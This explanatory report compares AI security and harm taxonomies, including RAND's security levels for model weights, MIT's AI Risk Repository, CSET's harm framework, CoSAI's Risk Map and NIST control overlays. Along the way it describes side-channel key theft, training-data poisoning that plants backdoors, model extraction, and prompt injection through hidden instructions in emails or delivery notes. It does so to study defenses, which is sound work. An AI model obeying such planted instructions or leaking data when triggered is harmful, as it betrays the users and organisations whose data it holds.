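A side-channel attack extracts information from a machine's physical behavior, such as its power consumption, sound or radio emissions. Many experts think stealing the full weights this way is infeasible, because the file is enormous and the channel is slow. But if the weights are encrypted, an attacker could use the channel to recover the key instead, which is short. The attacker would still have to obtain the encrypted file by another route before decrypting it.

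RAND scores this vector 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, so dedicated measures begin at SL4. At that level, the company must protect the storage setup against eavesdropping and the simplest emission attacks. It must also prohibit devices near the setup, which makes it harder to get a receiver close enough to pick up a useful signal.

At SL5, the company also has to inject noise and add time delays to disguise what the machine is doing. The model must take the same time for every response, so that an attacker can't learn anything from differences in response time. Weights that aren't in production use sit on a completely isolated network, which leaves fewer ways to send out a stolen key.

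The low score for OC3 is debatable. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000, well within an OC2 attacker's budget, and OC3 includes insiders who may already work in the building. Cheap equipment doesn't by itself justify a higher score, because the score also reflects whether the target has the weakness and whether the attacker would accept the risk. Still, RAND reports that experts' opinions varied especially widely on side-channel attacks. If the experts had given OC3 a 2, dedicated measures would have started at SL3 under the rule. Instead, an SL3 company has to rely on general precautions, such as regular sweeps for unauthorized devices.

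### How the scheme has developed

RAND designed the security levels partly for AI companies' safety policies. By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks that link a model's capabilities to the precautions it requires. RAND observed that such policies often defined a level of protection by the attackers it should stop, without a concrete plan for stopping them. The security levels offer a rough plan, and policymakers can use them to ask a company what its promise means in practice.

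RAND says, however, that its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Even if a company passes the external reviews that SL2 requires, no one has the authority to certify that it meets that level. Another RAND report, on security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, identifies four foundations of an effective regime: capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. The security levels could supply the requirements, but the other three would have to come from elsewhere.

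The largest revision, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, applies the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems more capable or efficient. They keep the nine groups and the five attacker grades but list 44 vectors, including six specific to algorithmic insights. One of the six is shoulder surfing, which means reading someone's screen from behind. This can be enough to steal an insight that fits into a few sentences, but not terabytes of weights.

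The new list of 44 vectors only partly overlaps with the 2024 list of 38. Password cracking and model distillation (training an imitation on a model's answers) no longer have their own entries, while seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants now do. A team that has already checked the 2024 list therefore can't just add six vectors. The team also needs to label its security levels for weights and insights separately, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the two. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

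The 2024 list omits the poisoning of training data because RAND considered it unlikely to be part of a theft of weights. The 2026 list covers a different asset and so includes one form of this attack, in which an adversary poisons the data so that the deployed model leaks insights when triggered.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker grades unchanged. This may be a mistake, because the grades are based on people, time and money, and a small group with capable AI tools can now do work that used to need a larger one. A $10,000 operation could therefore be more dangerous than its grade indicates. In 2024, RAND had already marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly (social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks), so their scores need the most frequent review.

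SL5, the highest level, remains the hardest to specify. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet achieve it, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The main difficulty was keeping the weights isolated while the model stayed online for customers. RAND recommended developing a device similar to a hardware security module, which stores and uses cryptographic keys without revealing them, but with an interface designed for machine learning. Some of the experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

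Under the 2026 benchmark for insights, the top level could mean travel restrictions for staff, living quarters on site and a ban on remote work on the protected insights. The benchmark also calls for isolated, shielded facilities that can take years to build and accredit, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need this level to start planning early. That is sensible for the facilities, but living quarters are harder to justify before a company has decided that its insights are worth such disruption.

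### What a single asset leaves out

Because the list covers a single asset, a security team has a clear goal and can check whether it has a suitable defense against each of the 38 vectors, given the attacker it expects. RAND stresses that strong defenses against one group of vectors don't make up for a gap in another, since each group can offer a separate path to the weights. For example, a company may guard its main servers well and still lose the weights through a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete.

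Good answers to all 38 questions don't prove that the weights are safe. RAND says the list isn't exhaustive and assumes that states have methods unknown to other experts. Focusing on one asset limits what belongs on the list but doesn't show which entries are missing. The list also covers fewer threats than the word "asset" suggests. In Intel's grid of assets and capabilities, it would include ways of reading the weights but not ways of changing or withholding them.

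The list's most serious omission is corruption of the model. A laboratory could meet every requirement of SL5 and prevent any theft, yet still give its customers a model with a backdoor, such as the one that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 poisoned documents.

RAND's list also excludes misuse through the normal interface, such as persuading a chatbot to help with a crime, because it doesn't require the weights. The list does include two attacks made through that interface, distillation and model extraction (inferring weights from a large number of answers). A laboratory that monitors queries for these attacks may be able to use the same monitoring against misuse, but RAND's list doesn't cover what misuse to look for.

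RAND acknowledges these limits, which are reasonable for a laboratory that has valuable weights and separate plans for its other risks. The list is of little use to the company in the brochure case. That attack is outside RAND's scope because the supplier used a hidden instruction, ran no code and took only the rival bids. The list is equally unhelpful for a model whose developer has published the weights, since there is nothing left to steal.

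OWASP's data security list, *GenAI Data Security Risks and Mitigations 2026*, suits the chatbot's owner better. Its asset is data, from training sets to users' prompts and the model's outputs. OWASP developed it separately from the Top 10, and its *GenAI Data Security Initiative* describes it as a taxonomy of 21 risks that follows data through a system. The first entry, Sensitive Data Leakage, fits the stolen bids. Another covers unsanctioned data flows, which could include an employee pasting confidential documents into an unapproved chatbot.

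Data is much harder to build a threat list around than weights. Nearly every part of a chatbot handles data, which makes it closer to the bank's money in Shostack's example. The company can't keep the bids on an isolated network if it wants the chatbot to compare them. An asset-centric list for data therefore has to cover many more places, and the team can't get as simple a goal from it.

The two lists also use different criteria for how much protection is enough. OWASP sorts the mitigations for each risk into three tiers, Foundational, Hardening and Advanced, according to how mature an organization's security is. A small company can use these tiers to decide where to begin. But if it holds secrets that a foreign intelligence agency wants, it won't know from finishing the first tier whether it could stop that agency. RAND's levels give a rough answer for weights, because each level is defined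 by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop.

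## The MIT and CSET lists: sorting by harm

RAND leaves each company to judge how much damage a stolen model could do. Harm-centric lists instead start from the damage. Widely used ones for AI come from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

### How MIT collected its risks

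MIT's AI Risk Repository compiles risks from other lists. The researchers searched the literature for published classifications of AI risk, followed references in both directions, and consulted experts, then extracted every risk named in the documents they found. *The AI risk repository* (2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks as of March 2026. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, each record includes its source's title and authors, supporting quotations and page numbers, so readers can check entries against the original.

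The first release, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The total has since more than doubled to 1,725. Different frameworks often describe the same problem in different words, and each description can become an entry, so the list contains fewer than 1,725 separate dangers and its growth doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI has become.

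Merging lists is a good way to find gaps in each one. When the repository first appeared, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that even the most thorough framework left out about 30 percent of the risks found across all the frameworks reviewed. A company that relies on one published list can therefore expect it to have large gaps.

### Sorting by domain and by cause

The researchers sort every risk in two separate ways. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

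| Domain | Subdomains | Example of a subdomain | What the domain is named after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination & Toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups | Harm |
| Privacy & Security | 2 | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Something worth protecting |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information | Bad output |
| Malicious Actors | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | The people responsible |
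| Human-Computer Interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use | The setting |
| Socioeconomic & Environmental | 6 | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | What suffers |
| AI System Safety, Failures & Limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness | Flaws in the system |

*The AI risk repository* describes this as sorting by effects, which is only partly true. Suppose one person loses her savings to a scammer who uses a cloned voice, and another loses his because a chatbot gave him false financial advice by mistake. The harm is the same, but the scam belongs under Malicious Actors and the false advice under Misinformation. The repository therefore has the same mixture of names as the OWASP Top 10, but it covers a much wider range of risks, with subdomains that include job losses, the environmental harm from data centres, and the welfare of AI systems.

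The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by entity, intent and timing. The entity is the AI system or a human, depending on whose decision or action caused the problem. The intent is intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it was unexpected. The timing is before or after deployment. Each category also has an "Other" value for unclear cases, which makes 27 possible combinations. The risk of a deployed chatbot inventing a drug dose would be classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

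A user can filter the database by both taxonomies, for instance to find unintentional privacy risks. This is more useful than either taxonomy alone. A hospital worried about accidents can exclude scams.

### What CSET counts as AI harm

MIT's repository collects things that could go wrong, while CSET's AI Harm Framework is designed to identify and analyse harm, including harm that has already happened. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) introduced the framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* so that people who monitor harm could compare their results. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* summarizes the four elements an event must have to qualify: an entity that experienced harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

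The link requirement excludes most irrelevant cases. If a hospital's triage software ranks a patient too low and her condition worsens while she waits, all four elements are present. If she slips on a wet floor in the same hospital, she is also harmed in a building that uses AI, but the software had nothing to do with her fall.

CSET's framework lets users supply their own definitions of harm within a common structure. Two teams can therefore both use the framework and still count different events, so they need to publish their definitions with their figures. CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur, so an analyst can count actual injuries and study near misses without mixing the two.

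CSET made its own version for the AI Incident Database, a community-run collection of reports about AI failures and misuse. The database had more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By March 2026 it had 1,366, drawn from 5,499 reports. It classes an alleged harm or near-harm as an "incident" and harm that may happen later as an "issue".

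CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Its labels cover less than a quarter of the incidents now in the database, and none that happened after annotation ended. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* also found that most reports have only basic fields, such as a title, a date and the organization that deployed the system. A regulator who searches by CSET's harm fields could easily mistake an unlabelled incident for a harmless one.

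MIT has since used language models to label the incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each one in 13 harm categories, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten categories come from CSET's taxonomy, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Because the tracker rates one incident at a time, it doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. The repository does include those harms, and the small number of job losses in the tracker doesn't mean they haven't happened.

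### How far annotators agree

MIT asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to classify ten incidents independently, using only the raw reports. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for risk levels under the EU's AI Act. By the usual reading, these scores are "fair" and "moderate".

The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 1 and 4 count nine times as much as ratings of 2 and 3. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the amount expected by chance. At 0.31, the two experts' weighted disagreement was 69 percent of that amount.

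The low kappa makes the ratings a poor basis for ranking individual incidents by severity, though it may understate how often the reviewers gave the same rating. Each incident received ten severity ratings, one per type of harm, and few incidents cause ten types of harm, so most of the ratings may have been Negligible. In that case, chance agreement would be high, and a few disagreements could lower kappa sharply.

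Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, though the reviewers had agreed little on severity. The AI Act levels were harder, and four of the eight models did worse than chance. After MIT rewrote the instructions, the best model reached the reviewers' level of agreement, but MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents. MIT plans a larger study and a separate set of incidents for checking the results. Both are needed before anyone relies on small differences between categories.

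### Can ethical theory make a list of harms complete?

The repository takes its contents from earlier lists, so it also has their gaps. For *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, Khan and Prithula (2026) checked a list of harms against moral philosophy to try to give it a firmer basis. Their taxonomy, HARM66+, has at least 66 types of harm in 11 categories. Five categories cover harm to the outside world, such as ecosystems, infrastructure and companies, and six cover harm to individuals, such as injury, psychological damage and loss of money.

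A companion list classifies the victims, which include living people, groups, institutions, animals, ecosystems, built systems and abstract goods such as democratic norms. It also includes the dead, whose reputation or digital remains somebody might misuse. Most security lists don't include the dead, so this one could be useful to a company that sells chatbots imitating dead relatives.

Khan and Prithula claim "normative completeness" for HARM66+. As part of their evidence, they rated each category under 11 ethical theories, including utilitarianism, deontology and the ethics of care. In their ratings, every category is unethical under every theory, though sometimes only indirectly or under certain conditions. Support for this judgment is strongest for physical or medical harm and weakest for digital and technological harm.

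These ratings help answer the objection that a category doesn't belong on the list. They can't reveal a missing category, because the theories were applied only to categories already on it. The significance tests add little evidence. The published figures match a comparison of each average rating with zero, the natural score for a neutral theory. Since none of the ratings is neutral, the averages were bound to be above zero.

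Khan and Prithula also removed each category in turn and checked whether some harm could then no longer be expressed. This was true for all 11, which suggests that none is redundant. But this test can't detect a missing category either, because it only covers categories already on the list.

Khan and Prithula's strongest evidence is that the taxonomy covers all the harm in more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents. This is a real test, but HARM66+ has an entry called "AI and Automation Harm", which could cover almost any AI incident. The list of victims also has entries for other groups, other organizations and other life forms. They also tried the taxonomy on 16 works of science fiction, which is a sensible way to look beyond the historical record, although fiction can also leave out possible harms.

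HARM66+ is therefore broad but not exhaustive, as the plus sign in its name indicates. Khan and Prithula expect to add harms at the lower levels while the 11 categories stay fixed. The entries also overlap more than they intend. Fraud appears both as a corporate harm and as a financial harm to individuals, and privacy appears in two categories.

The taxonomy is more convincing as a set of prompts. Khan and Prithula give the example of a university that uses AI to grade essays. The usual checks would cover data quality, bias and security. HARM66+ adds students' loss of control over decisions about them, the stress of opaque judgments, and declining trust in the degree. An administrator could consider all of these in an afternoon before buying the software.

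### Working backwards from exposed medical data

Suppose a stranger learns a patient's diagnosis, and the clinic finds that an AI system was involved. HARM66+ lists this as the loss or disclosure of medical privacy. MIT's repository puts it in subdomain 2.1, which covers systems that leak, memorize or correctly infer sensitive information. Both entries describe what happened to the patient without identifying what the clinic has to repair.

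Here are four invented explanations, with labels that follow MIT's causal definitions.

| Cause | What happened | Causal labels | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | An email contained a hidden instruction, and the clinic's AI assistant sent out the record | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Stop the assistant from sending data out while it handles outside mail |
| Design flaw | The chatbot searches all records without checking who is asking | Human, unintentional, pre-deployment | Check permissions before each search |
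| Operator error | A receptionist pasted the record into an unapproved chatbot and shared the conversation through a public link | Human, unintentional, post-deployment | Provide an approved tool, block the others and train staff |
| Memorizing model | A developer trained the model on patients' notes, and it repeated one of them | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Remove the notes from the training data and retrain |

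Each repair leaves the other three problems in place. Retraining the model won't stop the receptionist. Permission checks won't stop the hidden instruction if the assistant runs with the permissions of a doctor who is allowed to see the record. The clinic would also need a security engineer, an application developer, an office manager and a machine learning team to make the four repairs.

The causal labels separate the four cases, so MIT's two taxonomies together are much more informative than the harm alone. An analyst could still argue about the timing of the last case, because the model memorized the note before deployment and leaked it afterwards. The labels are also too broad to select a control, since "Human, unintentional, pre-deployment" fits both the missing permission check and a careless choice of training data. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* makes a similar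 division among six mechanisms drawn from the AI Incident Database. The intentional ones include harm by design, misuse and cyberattacks, and the unintentional ones include failures of the AI.

Knowing the harm is enough to choose a few measures that help whatever the cause. While the investigation continues, the clinic can start by keeping fewer records within reach of AI systems, deleting old ones, and preparing to warn patients quickly. These measures limit the damage, but the leak will happen again until somebody finds out which of the four explanations is true.

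### Links to controls, losses and insurance

MIT has a separate database of mitigations, with a draft taxonomy that sorts them into categories and subcategories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the contents as governance, technical, operational, transparency and accountability controls. The clinic could use these headings to check that it hasn't bought software for a problem that needs a change in office procedure. But permission checks and retraining could both count as technical controls, so that heading wouldn't help the clinic choose between them. The initiative also tells users to separate mitigation actions from evidence that they work.

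In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) invited comment on a prototype that lets users explore MIT's datasets together. It links risks, incidents and mitigations through shared categories, which should save a lot of searching. The clinic would still have to establish the cause of its leak before choosing among the mitigations. A MITRE report that MIT added to the repository in December 2025 goes further for a narrow class of system. It derives risks from 135 incidents with chatbots, links them to mitigations and provides a protocol for putting those mitigations in place.

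A finance director needs to express threats as sums of money. Hernan Huwyler's *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* sorts 53 threats into nine domains and ties each domain to one or more of five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. Threats in the privacy domain, for example, lead mainly to confidentiality and legal losses, such as fines under European data protection law. The organization then estimates how often each event will happen and how much it will cost, and a computer simulates many possible years to find a suitable amount to hold in reserve.

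Suppose the clinic expects one leak every five years, each costing $500,000. Its average loss is $100,000 a year, but it needs a reserve of $500,000 to cover its losses in 95 percent of simulated years, because about 18 percent of years contain at least one leak and fewer than 2 percent contain more than one. A control that halves the frequency saves $50,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying at $30,000, although the reserve stays the same. The clinic can't compare controls by price using a list of harms alone, because it also needs the frequency and cost of those harms.

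The taxonomy supplies the categories for this calculation, but the frequencies and costs must come from experts and past records. Its validation is also weaker than it looks. Huwyler classified all 133 incidents in a sample from the AI Incident Database, but 81 of them went into a single domain, Misuse, which covers everything from prompt injection to deepfakes and employees' use of unapproved tools. In the methods section, the most common failures are unreliable outputs and biases, but in the results misuse comes first, at 61 percent. The two sections also give different dates for the sample. Using these figures to estimate frequency would be unwise until somebody reconciles them.

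Insurance offers another way to link threats to money. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats, mostly from OWASP and MITRE lists, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material.

| Insurer's public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covers the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
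| Silent: neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 6.4% |
| No position, or the product is unrelated | 969 | 67.8% |

The first row is an upper bound because Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer's advertising named it, but what an insurer would pay depends on the contract. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes explicit AI cover as a step forward but says that inconsistent products make it more complicated to buy.

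The cause of a harm matters to insurers as much as to engineers. Eight products expressly cover the disclosure of sensitive information, but none expressly covers employees' use of unapproved AI tools, and several exclude it. If the receptionist caused the leak by using such a tool, the clinic's insurer might not pay, even if the policy covers disclosure.

One threat in the study leads directly to a control. The programmer Simon Willison calls it the lethal trifecta, in which an AI agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The clinic's assistant and the chatbot in the brochure case both had all three. No insurance product clearly covers or excludes the combination. Leung and colleagues advise companies to remove one of the three parts before thinking about insurance, which is good advice because companies can do so without waiting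 for better filters.

The amount of cover available for a threat does not show how often it occurs. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public incidents that found no cases of model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, yet seven products cover it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may still be common, since a forecast that gets slightly worse each month rarely reaches the news.

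### Who can use a list of harms

Sorting by harm suits a board because it has to decide which losses the organization can tolerate, and it can discuss exposed patients or lost jobs without learning technical terms such as "embedding." Regulators similarly need to know which people a rule would protect, and CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* recommends the framework to policymakers for that purpose. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a joint project with MIT that matched more than 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks and other subjects, which could show a legislator what existing rules already address. Insurers also benefit from sorting by harm, provided that somebody records the cause of each harm as well.

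These groups also need accidents and misuse on the list. A scammer can clone a voice without breaking into the company that made the software. Misinformation is also prominent in OWASP's incident data, which suggests that false answers are too common to treat as a minor problem.

Engineers get much less from these lists, partly because one harm can have several causes. The AI Incident Database also lumps together technologies as different as self-driving cars and chatbots, as TIME reported in January 2026. An engineer who works on car brakes can't do much with a report about a chatbot, even if both technologies injured someone. One remedy is to add technical fields to the same records. The database does this with a taxonomy called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which records what a system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure occurred. The engineer could use these fields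 to find the relevant reports.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the record of cases is a biased sample because people report incidents voluntarily. For example, journalists are less likely to cover an incident that slightly harms one person than one that kills someone.

Intrusions that haven't yet hurt anyone are the most serious omission for a security team. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in a hospital's diagnostic model and waits. No patient has been harmed, so the case doesn't meet CSET's definition of actual harm. An analyst could record it as harm that may occur, if somebody discovers the backdoor and can say what it might do. The security team can't wait for that analysis, because it has to take the model out of use the same day, and for that it needs to know which files the attacker changed.

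## The CoSAI Risk Map and NIST overlays: linking threats to controls

A company may need a list of harms for its board and a list of techniques for its incident responders. It can serve both by keeping separate tables of risks, system components, controls and responsible people, and recording which entries belong together. Each defender can then start from the table they understand and follow the links to the others. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) maintains a set of tables like this, and NIST is working on a narrower project that links attacks to controls.

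### What CoSAI found missing elsewhere

CoSAI is an open project whose contributors include staff from Google, Cisco, Amazon, IBM and Anthropic. Its paper *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) reviews existing frameworks from the point of view of people who defend AI systems. The table below summarizes its assessments.

| Framework | Main strength | What defenders still lack |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A systematic way to identify and govern risks | Specific steps for reducing them |
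| Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Securing access to AI systems | Any advice on the behaviour of the model itself |
| MITRE ATLAS | Descriptions of attackers' tactics | Countermeasures |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Advice that organizations can act on at once | Risks beyond language models, and a fit with company-wide risk management |
| Amazon's Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix | Working out who is responsible for security | Technical detail |
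| MIT AI Risk Repository | Discovering risks | Guidance on mitigation |

CoSAI thinks the biggest problem is that the frameworks operate at different levels, with nothing connecting them. One includes instructions for boards, such as "establish AI governance", and another includes instructions for engineers, such as "implement gradient masking", which makes it harder to calculate which inputs will fool a model. Teams also lose time reconciling terms where frameworks overlap, so CoSAI wants the frameworks to converge instead of multiplying.

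The diagnosis is convincing, but the criticism of ATLAS is too harsh. ATLAS had 26 mitigations two months later, and CoSAI's own tables now link to some of them. Calling them too general would have been fairer. CoSAI also says ATLAS documents more than 80 techniques observed in production, but some ATLAS techniques have worked only in research. The paper reports no trial in which defenders used the frameworks, so its judgments are best treated as the opinion of experienced practitioners.

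### Four tables and their links

In September 2025, Google donated data from its Secure AI Framework, including the Risk Map, to CoSAI. CoSAI announced the donation in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). It keeps the map in four files, for components, risks, controls and "personas" (roles). The components fall into four groups: data, infrastructure, model and application.

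The record for the control Adversarial Training and Testing links it to five risks, including prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive data. This control exposes a model to hostile inputs so that it learns to withstand them. The record lists the model as the component concerned, and model providers and application developers as the roles concerned. It also links to three ATLAS mitigations. Because every link is an identifier, software can trace a control to its risks or a risk to its controls.

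Model Exfiltration, the theft of a model, is a good risk to follow through all four tables because RAND's list covers much of the same material. The entries below come from Google's original version of the map.

| Table | Entry | What a defender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Model storage and model serving | Where the theft can happen |
| Risks | Model Exfiltration | Insiders, or outsiders using an insider's account, may take the model's code or weights |
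| Controls | Keep an inventory of models and data; restrict who can reach them; build and deploy with tools that are secure by default | What to put in place |
| Roles | For the tooling control, model creators, and model consumers if they store models | Who has to do it |

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* also distinguishes where a risk enters a system, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it. For Model Exfiltration, all three are in storage and serving, so one infrastructure team can handle most of the work. The role column is useful to a company that only calls a supplier's model over the internet. Such a company stores no weights, so it can skip the tooling control for this risk.

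Tracing the links from a control back to its risks helps an engineer justify spending on it. Google also lists secure-by-default tooling under Data Poisoning, Model Source Tampering and Model Deployment Tampering, so the engineer can cite four risks instead of one.

The entry is much less detailed than RAND's list, and its real-world example does not fully match its controls. Google cites the leak of Meta's Llama model, which bypassed Meta's process for approving licences. If someone Meta had approved passed on a copy, tighter access to Meta's storage would not have helped.

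### NIST's overlays

SAFE-AI links ATLAS to the SP 800-53 catalogue. In its own project, NIST starts from the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2e2025, and writes an overlay for each way of using AI. An overlay selects and tailors controls, and may also fill in details that the catalogue leaves to the organization, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST says that using an overlay is voluntary.

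NIST (2026) describes three steps in an annotated outline for predictive AI. The project team first maps the attacks and mitigations in the taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls. It then identifies the controls that an organization should already have, assuming the organization has adopted NIST's standard set for systems of moderate impact. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use case. The outline's two example workflows predict when machines will need maintenance and screen job applicants' CVs.

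The outline covers 11 sample controls in full and labels each with the attacks it concerns. Three are labeled NISTAML.031, the taxonomy's identifier for model extraction, which means copying a model by studying its answers. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, an addition to a basic control.

| Control | In the moderate set? | NIST's draft guidance for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| SC-07(10), prevent exfiltration | No | Protect information that could help someone attack the model, and test whether an attacker can feed it data that makes it reveal more |
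| SC-05(03), detect and monitor denial of service | No | Watch for uncontrolled queries and unusual activity |
| SI-04(02), automated real-time analysis | Yes | Flag responses outside the normal range, which may indicate an attempt to extract information |

An organization with the moderate set therefore has one of the three controls and needs to add the other two. With all three, it would have a better chance of noticing someone who sends millions of queries in a week. An attacker who spreads the same queries over a year and many accounts could still succeed. The attack label doesn't distinguish a control that stops extraction from one that might detect it.

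The labels are also incomplete. The guidance for SI-04(02) mentions detecting evasion (inputs altered to fool the model), but the control is labeled only for extraction. A search for evasion's identifier, NISTAML.022, returns four other controls. These cover how the organization develops, reviews and changes the system, and none detects an attack in progress. This may change, because NIST calls the selection incomplete and proposes 48 more controls, including input validation.

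For now, the overlay mostly adds explanation. All 11 sample controls have new discussion text, but only one has a recommended setting and none has a changed requirement. The discussion may help an engineer, but it is less useful to an assessor, who needs something definite to check.

NIST's progress on the overlays has been slow. It first aimed to publish a draft for the first use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved that date to April to June 2026 and planned to finish the whole series in 2027. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and still lists the January outline as the latest document. The company in the brochure case needs the overlay for generative AI, which comes after the one for predictive AI.

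### What a link can record

CoSAI's links between risks and controls and NIST's attack labels show only that two entries are related. NIST has published a guide to making more informative links, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), which calls a bare link of this kind a concept crosswalk. A crosswalk points readers to relevant material, but they have to read both entries to find out whether the two mean the same thing, one includes the other, or one only helps with the other.

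One of the more informative mapping styles uses ideas from set theory. The examples here come from a mapping between NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Cybersecurity entry (A) and privacy entry (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B cover the same ground | Managing the credentials of "users" and of "individuals" |
| Superset | A covers everything in B and more | Physical access to assets, and physical access to data and devices |
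| Subset | B covers everything in A and more | The previous example read from B to A |
| Intersects | A and B overlap, but each has something the other lacks | Access to assets and buildings, and access to data and devices |

The guide has a fifth value for unrelated entries. The mapper also has to say whether they compared the wording, the meaning, or the result of carrying out each entry, and this choice can change the value. The two entries about credentials only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people.

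Another style records how one entry supports another. For instance, Scarfone and colleagues describe an identity governance tool, which manages people's accounts and permissions. The tool is "integral to" account management (AC-2) but only "precedes" the control on where information may flow (AC-4). A company needs the tool before it can enforce AC-4, but installing the tool isn't enough to enforce it. If the mapping simply linked the tool to both controls, the two relations would look identical, and a hurried assessor could mark both controls as met. That mistake would matter in the brochure case, where AC-4 is one of the controls that could have kept the rival bids from leaving the company.

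These relations work best between entries of the same kind. Prompt injection can't be a subset of access control, because one is an attack and the other is a safeguard. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't map the parts of a particular technology to threats and countermeasures, and they allow custom styles. A threat list could use three relations of its own, in which the control prevents the attack, detects it, or limits the damage. Adding them to the Risk Map would probably take less work than writing the tables did.

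### Why mappings do not chain

When several lists are linked, following two correct links in a row may not give a correct third link. Suppose a delivery company's chatbot takes an order number from a customer and reads delivery notes written by outside carriers. One mapping correctly links two attack techniques to the same weakness, which is that the model does not keep data apart from instructions. Another correctly links that weakness to two controls.

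| Technique | Control reached through the weakness | Does the control stop the technique? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer types an instruction into the order number field | Accept only digits in that field | Yes |
| A customer types an instruction into the order number field | Remove invisible text from delivery notes | No |
| A carrier hides an instruction in a delivery note | Accept only digits in the order number field | No |
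| A carrier hides an instruction in a delivery note | Remove invisible text from delivery notes | Only if the instruction is invisible |

The four links produce four paths from a technique to a control, and two of them lead to a control that does not stop the attack. A company that chose the digit check could show an auditor a path from the carrier's attack to a working safeguard, and the attack would still succeed. The path would show that the control stops the attack only if the technique needed the weakness on that path and the control removed that weakness everywhere the technique could reach.

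Recording how entries relate shows which chains of links are safe, at least between entries of the same kind. This table applies the ordinary rules for sets and assumes that both links compare the same thing, such as meaning.

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | A has the same relation to C as B has |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Intersects | Subset | A and C share something |
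| Subset | Superset | Nothing |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing |
| Bare link | Bare link | Nothing |

The fourth row describes a common mistake, which is to go from a specific entry to a broad category and then to a different specific entry under it. A stolen signing key and a poisoned dataset can both belong under "Supply Chain" and have nothing else in common. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that the way A supports B may differ from the way B supports C, so readers should check the purpose and assumptions of each mapping.

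The same problem affects the route from OWASP through ATLAS and SAFE-AI to SP 800-53. This route is a good way for a US agency to find candidate controls, but the agency still has to check whether each one would stop the original attack in its own system.

### Who can enter, and which gaps show

Linked tables work well for defenders with particular needs. Google's *SAIF Map* lets a reader follow one risk through development or look up the risks for a component or a type of organization. An infrastructure engineer can begin with model storage, an auditor with a control, and a manager with the role her team plays. CoSAI also refers readers to a four-phase method by Omar Santos, one of its co-chairs, that begins with the risks for each role and later builds security into everyday software development.

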